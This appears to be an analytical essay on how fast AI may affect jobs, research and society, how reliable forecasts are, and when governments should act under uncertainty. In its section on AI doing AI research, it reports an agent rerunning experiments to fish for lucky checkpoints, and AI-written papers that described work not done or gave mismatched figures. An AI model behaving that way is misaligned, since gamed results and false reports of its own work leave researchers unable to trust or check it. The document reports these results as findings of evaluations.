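The clearest sign that AI is affecting jobs comes from young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In earlier work, they used records from a large payroll company to compare more and less exposed occupations within the same firms. This comparison removes the effects of shocks that hit all of a firm's staff equally, but not of shocks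 that mainly hit exposed jobs. Programming, for example, is highly exposed to AI, but technology firms also hired heavily in 2021 and then cut back when interest rates rose.

The 19% is a gap between two groups, so it does not mean that one in five young workers lost a job. Firms can create such a gap just by hiring fewer beginners. Consistent with this, the Banque de France reports in *Generative AI* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it finds no discernible fall in the total number of people working in them.

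Evidence from Canada is less consistent with AI as the cause. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy could explain that pattern. The three studies suggest that AI has made it harder for some young people to get their first job in certain occupations but has not yet caused mass unemployment. Small changes in hiring can add up, since a firm that stops recruiting juniors will have fewer experienced staff in ten years.

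### Mathematics and medicine

Mathematics changed much faster than the economy as a whole. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results.

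Mathematics has few of the usual bottlenecks. A proof needs no laboratory, patients or building permit, and a computer can check it if someone writes it in a formal language. Mathematicians can use a new model the day it is released. MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted in 2025 that progress would speed up most in subjects like this.

Some of the profession's institutions have changed little. Universities employ mathematicians partly to teach, and a department may take years to change its degree courses or the number of professors it hires. The survey measured what young mathematicians expected rather than how many had left, and worried mathematicians may have been more likely to answer. But expectations alone can change a profession if they deter talented students from joining it.

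In medicine, most of the time is spent after the discovery. Researchers settled the design of Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine within two days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020. American regulators authorised it in December, which was extraordinarily fast. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only two days out of eleven months.

Some of that time was administrative. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the regulator's advisers met to discuss Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency must give 15 days' notice of such meetings. A government could shorten that delay by changing a rule. Other delays come from the disease. The main trial of lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's, followed each patient for 18 months because the disease progresses slowly and a shorter trial might have missed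 the benefit.

A long trial delays each new drug but doesn't necessarily limit how many drugs arrive each year. If AI designed 100 promising drugs and researchers tested them all at once, patients might wait eight years for the first and then get dozens in quick succession. The limit would be the number of patients, doctors and hospitals available for trials. Decades' worth of new treatments could therefore arrive in a short period, but with several years' warning. That warning would allow time for the gradual reforms that Kapoor and colleagues recommend, such as making drug testing more efficient.

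Most institutions do some work that AI could speed up quickly, as in mathematics, and some that would still take time, as in medicine. A law firm can draft contracts with AI tomorrow, but a court still has to hear both sides and give them time to prepare. A forecast for "the economy" or "society" hides these differences, and governments might do better to ask which steps in each of their services could speed up suddenly.

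### Whether AI can do AI research

AI research resembles mathematics in some ways, because much of it consists of writing code and testing it on a computer. If AI could do all of this research, AI capabilities might advance much faster. Most tests of the ability to do AI research give AI agents a score to improve, but researchers also have to choose good questions and recognise when an approach has failed.

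Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested these wider skills as part of CRUX, a project that evaluates AI on long, realistic tasks. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, internet access, computing power for experiments and $3,000 to spend on AI models. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded its work as if it were a conference submission.

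The human reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken. But they dismissed these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half the money unspent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when the team gave it one of the questions.

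Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped run the test, acknowledge that they are well known for doubting that explosive progress is near. But the scores were so low that a small bias would not have changed the verdict.

The research group Epoch AI found a similar result using a more objective measure. In its test, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), two models tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The better model's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement once Epoch AI accounted for its slower training. The other model, Claude Fable 5, reran nearly identical experiments until one looked good by chance, which it described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People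 would have to check such work carefully, which would take up some of the time that AI saves.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) objects that failures like these mostly come from older models. It cites a test of scientific work on which Opus 4.8 scored 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol 22%, Claude Fable 5.1 53% and GPT-6 Astra 65%. A summer result for Opus 4.8 may therefore be a poor guide even to the models available that autumn.

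A larger test in October, reported in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), did include GPT-6 Astra. Ten scientists, most from American national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers and listed the conditions a good one would have to meet. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15. None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed an honesty check, usually because they described work the agent had not done or gave figures that didn't match the agent's own records.

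Astra passed the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for most of the other models. Astra was also the grader, so it may have been lenient with its own work. The overall grading was strict, however, because a paper failed if it missed any one of many conditions. Lee and colleagues' results are consistent with AI reliability improving rapidly while independent research by AI is still some way off.

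Companies can work faster without fully independent AI researchers, however. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. People still set the priorities, and they had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided.

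The distinction between measurable tasks and open-ended research also supports the fast view. Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid progress in making AI more efficient, because efficiency is easy to measure. Falling costs account for most of the 25-fold annual growth in MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation. AI agents that are bad at original research might therefore keep that growth going, even if people still had to supply the new ideas.

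### Observations that would separate the two views

Repeating the CRUX test would provide some of the clearest evidence, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to do so with newer models and more papers. If the original authors started to accept the agents' work in 2027, an important bottleneck would be gone. If the agents kept failing while their scores on measurable tasks approached 100%, that would support Kapoor and colleagues' view that the gap between the two kinds of task is growing. OpenAI also aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

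The share of AI research that AI performs is another useful measure, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider any assumption of slow progress if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. A high share alone would show only that companies had delegated a lot of work, while the fast view also predicts that models will then improve more quickly each year.

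One way to test the fast view is to track pretraining loss, which measures how well new models predict text before any further training. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their records of it. Clearly accelerating improvement would support the fast view, but Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the measure does not depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Progress at that stage could speed up without affecting pretraining loss.

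Outside the laboratories, the fast view would gain support if American output per hour grew by more than 4% a year, about twice the present rate, for two years running. If firms employed fewer experienced staff in jobs exposed to AI, as well as hiring fewer beginners, that would also suggest they had begun to reorganise around AI. The bottleneck view would gain support if AI kept improving quickly while the share of workers using it daily rose by only a few percentage points a year and drug trials took as long as before.

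Both sets of observations could occur together. AI companies might automate most of their research by the end of 2028 while hospitals, courts and ministries still work much as they do now. A few companies would then have very powerful AI before most institutions had learned to use it, and unremarkable productivity figures would give voters little reason to prepare.

Outsiders may also struggle to see an acceleration inside a company. METR, an evaluation group, found that AI abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Anthropic gave METR unusual access to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then removed most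 of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster.

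## Whether the social effects of AI can be forecast

Forecasting how AI will affect wages, schools or elections requires predicting who will use it, what they will use it for, and how people and institutions will respond. Evaluators would need these predictions even if they knew exactly when AI would match the best human researchers.

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan. But each tool covered only certain conditions and needed a regulator's approval, and radiologists also had to advise other doctors and talk to patients. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology.

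AI capabilities are easier to forecast than adoption or social effects. A few companies build the leading models, their computing power has grown fairly steadily, and a test can often settle whether a prediction was right. Adoption depends on capabilities and also on millions of managers, customers and regulators, who consider costs and legal risks that capability tests don't measure. Social effects depend on all of this and on how people respond, including people who may never use AI, such as voters who want to tax it. Many of them will be trying to change the outcome that forecasters are trying to predict.

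Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish forecasts of AI's capabilities from forecasts of its economic effects. They point out that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. They rate the trend in computing power as a robust signal but give a low rating to forecasts of AI's effects on GDP and jobs.

### Unanticipated consequences

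In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why deliberate actions often have results that nobody intended. People may not know enough, or may wrongly assume that what worked before will work again. They may also want the immediate result so much that they ignore other effects. For example, a school that buys an AI tutor to raise this year's test scores may not consider whether pupils will stop helping each other.

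AI's effects on one institution can also spread to others. Suppose AI lets people write an appeal against a benefits decision in five minutes. So many people appeal that tribunals fall a year behind, and the ministry uses AI to settle simple cases. A court then rules that a human must decide each one, so the ministry takes staff from another service to do it. Someone who had studied only AI's effect on lawyers' jobs would not have foreseen any of this. *AI Behavioral Science* warns that designers of AI systems tend to ignore such spillovers. Its example is a person who gets information from one AI and shares it through another, on a platform whose content feeds further AI systems.

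The paper also describes the world as moving "out of historical sample". Economists usually estimate how people will respond to a change from how people responded to similar changes in the past. They have good data on what happens when a factory closes, but none on what happens when most offices in a country need half as many staff.

Values can also change along with the technology. In a 1969 poll, most Americans said that in vitro fertilisation was against God's will. In 1978, a few weeks after the birth of the first baby conceived this way, 60% told Gallup they approved of it. A forecast of demand based on the earlier poll would have been far too low. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, which taught people to work hard and spend little. This made them rich, and their wealth then weakened the ethic. Similarly, a forecast that half of all teenagers will have an AI friend by 2040 could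 be correct and still mislead parents today about how parents in 2040 will feel about it. Whether that change would be for the better is a separate moral question.

### When people react

Merton also observed that a public prediction can alter the behaviour it describes. Karl Marx predicted that wealth would become ever more concentrated and workers ever poorer. Socialists spread this message, workers organised, and their unions slowed the trend.

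Predictions can also help bring about what they predict. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at regular intervals. Sarma and colleagues recount that chip companies began to plan around this trend, and that Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because any company that fell behind it would lose to its competitors. A widely believed forecast of powerful AI by 2028 could similarly attract investment that speeds up its development, or frighten governments into slowing it down.

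People can also change how AI develops by reacting to the effects it already has. On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres. Voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. In Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), opponents complain of utility bills, water use and air pollution.

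Many forecasts of AI progress extrapolate the growth of computing power, which requires sites for data centers. Few people who made such forecasts in 2022 would have thought to study local politics in North Dakota. The effects of the votes there are also hard to predict. Companies might build in other counties or abroad, or win residents over by paying for their own power stations. Because the votes were local, they may barely affect the country's total computing power. But if many more towns follow, computing could become scarcer and more expensive, and forecasters would have to revise their dates for AI capabilities as well as for adoption.

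### Six likely steps

Forecasts of social effects often take the form of a chain of events, such as this one:

1. AI can do most office work by 2032.
2. Most large firms use it for that work within three years.
3. A quarter of office jobs disappear.
4. Most of the people who lose their jobs blame the government.
5. Their votes bring a party with little respect for the law to power.
6. That party takes control of the courts.

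Suppose each step is 80% likely. If the steps are independent, the chance that all six happen is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 26%.

A story made entirely of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. But the steps are not independent, so if we know only that each has an overall chance of 80%, the chance that all of them happen could be anywhere from 0% to 80%.

A forecast that requires six steps is more likely to come true if the steps share a cause. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI advances quickly, in which case each step is 95% likely, and a 25% chance that it advances slowly, in which case each step is 35% likely. Each step still has an overall chance of 80%, but the chance of all six is about 55%, compared with about 26% if the steps were independent.

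The safest way to estimate the chance of a chain of events is to estimate each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying those figures is correct whether or not the steps are independent. Reactions to earlier steps can lower the result. If large job losses would prompt the government to pay generous benefits, step 4 might be only 40% likely once step 3 had happened. With the other five steps at 80%, the chance of the whole chain falls to 13%.

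A list of steps can make almost anything look improbable. A sceptic could split step 2 into buying the software, getting the lawyers' approval and persuading staff to use it. Giving each of these an 80% chance would cut the total from 26% to 17%, although nothing about the world has changed. The 26% also covers only one route to the final event. A party could take over the courts after a war or a banking crisis, so the overall chance of a takeover is higher than 26%.

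Adding detail to a forecast can make it seem more likely, even though it can't make it more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high, although two events together can never be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion made the break easier to imagine. Detailed scenarios about AI may seem more convincing than they should for the same reason.

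### The record of experts

The best-known test of political forecasting is in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Over almost two decades, he asked 284 experts to put probabilities on political and economic outcomes, such as whether a government would fall, and collected about 28,000 forecasts. The experts did little better than someone who gave every outcome an equal chance, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Events they called impossible happened about 15% of the time. Tetlock later wrote that their accuracy fell as they forecast further ahead, and approached chance at about five years.

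Tetlock had avoided easy questions, so the study does not show that nothing in politics is predictable. In later tournaments, some people, called "superforecasters", did consistently well on questions that mostly resolved within a year. They tended to break problems into parts, use past frequencies and change their minds in small steps.

Many social effects of AI would take much longer than a year to appear. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and found little that was useful. Most of the forecasts were too vague to score and gave no probabilities. They also usually could not be compared with a simple baseline, such as assuming that nothing would change. The review leaves open whether long-range forecasting works, because hardly anyone has tested it properly.

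Vague forecasts are still common. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's 2026 survey, 82% of experts said AI would play a "significantly larger role" in people's lives within ten years. This is very probably true, but it would be true in almost any future where people still use AI.

The results of one long-range forecast suggest that computing is relatively predictable. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Reviewers later judged that fewer than half had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Predictions of human-level AI have a worse record. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 such predictions in which those of experts could not be distinguished from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed.

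### Forecasts of AI since 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, including AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred on four benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6%. Anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would probably have got all four wrong, so they are not really four separate tests.

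Forecasters made the opposite mistake about green technology, much of which requires factories and heavy equipment. Different groups expected machines to remove between 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. Adjusting all forecasts towards faster change would therefore have improved those on AI but made those on green technology worse.

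Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. Accuracy on these short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risk, so the results do not show whose fears about 2100 are more reasonable.

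The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project that regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public about AI's abilities, adoption and effects. It also asks them to explain their views (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares some of the panel's forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened. The table combines some of these forecasts with a result from the 2022 tournament.

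| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened in July 2025 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
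| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effects on GDP and employment | No large effects yet (most forecasters) | None so far |

Forecasters were least accurate about capability and were right about GDP and employment, but this is weak evidence that social effects are easier to forecast. Employment usually changes slowly, so a forecast of little change over 18 months is nearly always right. The same forecast would have been just as easy to make in 2006, shortly before the financial crisis. The hard part is predicting when a slow-moving figure will change course, which these results do not test.

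Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026. Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters did, but he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic in general, but Todd thinks their forecasts were more accurate than those of most other groups. This record counts against dismissing such forecasts as marketing, but it covers only one period and does not show that the companies can reliably predict effects on jobs or politics.

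The wording of a forecasting question can make the answers easy to misinterpret. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would later judge that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. It at first reported the answers as the probabilities of those outcomes, which can differ from the expected shares. For example, someone who was 60% sure that progress would be moderate might expect 90% of panellists to agree on it afterwards. The institute corrected the report after readers pointed out the error, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

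### Timeline revisions in 2026

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It depicts AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Later that year, the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his forecast to about 2030. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The group later raised this estimate to about 75%.

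Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved earlier again in April 2026, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little.

Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

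Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. Their new forecast draws on several methods, most of which give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. But the methods could all be wrong together, because much of the evidence comes from one company over a short period, and METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold.

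Others also moved their forecasts earlier. Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its rapid progress in mathematics.

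The researcher Ege Erdil has seen much of the same evidence but expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published in November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The forecasts differ partly because they define the milestone differently, and AI could outperform every expert years before it automated all work. But even on similar questions, Erdil gives a much lower probability than Lifland and colleagues do.

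People should change their forecasts when they learn something new, but a government that needs five years to prepare can't plan around a date that moves from 2027 to 2030 and back within two years. Large revisions in a single direction suggest another problem, because forecasters who can tell that they will probably favour an earlier date next year should move the date now. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for artificial general intelligence moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A few surprises could explain this shift, or forecasters may have reacted too slowly to steady evidence.

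Nearly all these dates are about capability. Even if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, their forecast does not cover whether unemployment will rise in 2029 or what voters will do about it. They also want AI companies to pause and governments to reach an international agreement. If their forecast helped persuade companies and governments to do so, the date might pass without the AI they predicted, and nobody could tell whether the forecast had been right.

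### Short-range indicators and conditional forecasts

Forecasters can still help with questions about the next few months. A labour ministry could ask them every month to predict how many office workers will claim unemployment benefits in the next quarter and how many junior jobs firms will advertise. If claims kept exceeding the forecasts, officials would know that something had changed, even before they understood why.

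Such indicators should measure what people do rather than what they think AI is doing for them. Sarma and colleagues cite a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI has improved a lot since then, but people may still misjudge its effects.

AI could also make forecasts much cheaper. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems are about as accurate as superforecasters on a standard set of questions. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a 2026 tournament in which professional forecasters still beat the leading AI systems. One question was whether the US government would be treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk on 1 May, and it was. Cheap forecasts would let a small town ask hundreds of questions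 about its own schools and employers. But skill at predicting next month's news may not carry over to predicting the next decade. Also, if every town used the same AI system, they would all make the same mistakes.

Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions, because a minister who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a policy would change that chance. For example, forecasters could estimate unemployment among accountants with and without wage insurance. But if governments mostly introduce wage insurance when they expect heavy job losses, an accurate forecaster will predict higher unemployment with it than without it, even if the insurance helps. Only one of the two conditions can occur, so the forecast for the other can never be scored. A lottery that decided which regions got the insurance first would avoid both problems.

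### Scenario planning

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for several futures without deciding which is most likely. The oil company Shell made the method famous. In the early 1970s its planners described a future in which oil-producing countries sharply raised their prices. When this happened in 1973, Shell's managers had already thought about what they would do. Much of the evidence that the planning helped comes from people who worked at Shell, and companies rarely publicise scenarios that turned out to be useless.

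A ministry that pays unemployment benefits could start by listing what it expects in any future, such as an ageing workforce and old computer systems. It would then choose the uncertainties that matter most, perhaps how soon AI can do most office work and how quickly firms adopt it. Combining a fast and a slow version of each gives four scenarios. The ministry's existing plan to hire more caseworkers as claims rise might work in three of them but fail in the fourth, where claims triple within a year. Officials could design a simpler emergency payment for that scenario and agree on an early sign that it had begun.

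Exercises of this kind also show which assumptions affect people's advice. In 2024, the research organisation RAND ran AI war games in which participants' recommendations varied greatly depending on how they defined artificial general intelligence and how much time they thought they had. Officials who disagree about policy may therefore be imagining different technologies or timelines.

Scenarios are a poor way to estimate probabilities. Tetlock found that after experts had imagined several futures in detail, the probabilities they gave to the alternatives could add up to well over 100%. Scenarios also leave out possibilities nobody thought of. A planner in 2022 who based scenarios only on how fast AI improved and how fast firms adopted it would have had none in which towns voted against data centres.

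### A record that would show improvement

Forecasters can score a prediction by squaring the difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The superforecasters who gave a 2.3% chance of the Olympiad gold medal get about 0.95 on that question. One bad score means little, but an average over hundreds of varied questions would show whether people were improving.

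Forecasts of social outcomes such as youth employment, trust in courts or the use of AI companions should be more accurate than assuming no change or extending the trend, when made at least two or three years ahead. The record should include cases where the trend broke. People who forecast wages well may not be able to forecast elections, so each subject needs its own record.

The next large set of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. It covers the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. Another question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists; superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The expert panel also tracks how views change. In June 2026 it repeated a question from 2025 about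 AI's effect on society by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Researchers can already compare the two sets of answers, but they can't check which were right until 2040.

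## Whether to act early or wait for evidence

If people cannot forecast AI's social effects reliably, a government might prefer to wait for evidence. After two years of rising unemployment among office workers, it would know much more about what help they need. But by then firms might have reorganised around AI, and the companies that had gained most might be rich enough to block a new tax.

David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and still be able to change the technology. Collingridge thought that both conditions rarely hold at the same time. Early on, people can change the technology but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they can see the harm, "control has become costly and slow".

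*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. By the time people knew about both, they had built suburbs, shops and industries around the car, so changing its design or use meant changing those too.

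The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* considers knowledge and control separately to identify the risks that are hardest to manage. These include risks that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, and risks from broad, poorly defined capabilities. AI's social effects fit both descriptions.

### Decisions that are cheap to correct

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable. He had little faith in better forecasting and advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes can be discovered quickly and cheaply, do little harm in the meantime, and cost little to fix. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* adds some of his practical advice, such as keeping several technologies available, preferring low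 fixed costs, and using many small units instead of a few large ones.

Suppose a ministry wants AI to assess disability claims. It could sign a ten-year contract with one supplier and dismiss its caseworkers. Or it could try two suppliers in a few offices on one-year contracts, and have caseworkers check a random tenth of the decisions. The second plan costs more per claim, but the ministry could find a serious fault within weeks and go back to the old procedure.

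Croy objects that nobody can know early on how much of this flexibility to build in. People who could not foresee air pollution in 1908 could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it. The mistakes might also turn out to be trivial, and a less flexible approach may be better for an urgent problem such as finding an AIDS treatment. Croy therefore recommends a mixture of options, some of them easy to correct. The objection is strongest when people know almost nothing, but the ministry knows a good deal about how benefit systems fail and can be fairly sure it will need someone who can process a claim by hand.

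### Transparency first, binding rules later

In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used the Collingridge dilemma to explain why the company had changed its position on regulation. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Its own voluntary safety policies had shown how hard it is to set requirements for future models in advance. Amodei writes that if a company fixes a rigid list, requirements that hardly matter can easily take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Laws are much harder to revise than a company's own policy.

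Anthropic therefore supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents, such as California's SB 53 in 2025. Legislators could use the resulting evidence to write more precise rules later. Amodei thinks it is now time for such rules, mainly because the company's Claude Mythos Preview model showed that AI poses real risks to cybersecurity. The essay proposes requiring outside tests for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei would wait until the danger is clearer before adopting still stricter rules, like those for nuclear materials.

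This sequence follows Collingridge's advice fairly well, since a disclosure rule is easy to correct. But it works only if the evidence arrives before the worst harm and legislators then act quickly. Amodei worries that their first steps are already at least a year behind the technology. Small cyberattacks can give warning of larger ones, but an engineered pandemic might come without any earlier sign. Anthropic also has an interest in the details, because a large company can afford compulsory tests more easily than a small competitor.

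### A worked decision

A simple example shows when waiting is worth the risk. Suppose a government is considering a permanent income scheme for people who lose office jobs to AI. If the disruption is permanent, starting now gains 100 compared with doing nothing. If it is temporary, the scheme loses 60, because it costs a lot and is hard to abolish. At even odds, the expected value of acting now is

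0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20.

If the government waits, it learns which kind of disruption it faces and acts only if the disruption is permanent, so it never loses the 60. But there is a probability q that it can no longer act by then, perhaps because the profits it meant to tax have moved abroad. The expected value of waiting is

0.5 × 100 × (1 − q) = 50(1 − q).

If the chance to act is certain to remain, waiting is worth 50, which is 30 more than acting now. The extra 30 is the option value, the value of keeping the choice open until more is known. Acting now is better only if q is above 0.6.

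More generally, let p be the probability that the disruption is permanent, G the gain if it is, and L the loss if it is not. Acting now is better if

q > L(1 − p) / (Gp).

The table changes one assumption at a time. The last two rows go beyond the formula, because they change what waiting achieves.

| Change to the example | Acting now is better if q is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| Disruption is 70% likely to be permanent | 0.26 |
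| Disruption is 40% likely to be permanent | 0.90 |
| The scheme loses 20 instead of 60 if disruption is temporary | 0.20 |
| Acting later gains 70 instead of 100 | 0.43 |
| The later evidence is right only 80% of the time | 0.41 |

Cutting the loss from 60 to 20 has the largest effect, which supports Collingridge's advice. If the government can cancel a scheme at little loss, it may be worth starting early even when it could probably still act later. The odds of permanent disruption matter almost as much, and people disagree widely about them.

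*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the case for strong intervention can weaken as evidence arrives, because the intervention stops working. For example, closing a border does much more good before a virus has spread, when officials know least about it. The row in which acting later gains only 70 shows a mild version of this effect.

A government can also lose the ability to act later in more than one way. If there is a 40% risk that the tax base moves abroad and an independent 40% risk that the legislature refuses to act, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%. Either risk alone would favour waiting, but together they favour acting now.

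There are usually options between starting a full scheme and doing nothing. Suppose q is 0.7, so waiting is worth 15 and acting now is worth 20. At a cost of 5, the government could build the payment system and pass a law allowing it to start the scheme later. If this cut q to 0.2, preparing would be worth 50 × 0.8 − 5 = 35, more than either alternative. The advantage disappears if the preparations do not preserve the option to start later, for example because a later government lets the system decay.

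### What people can leave to later AI

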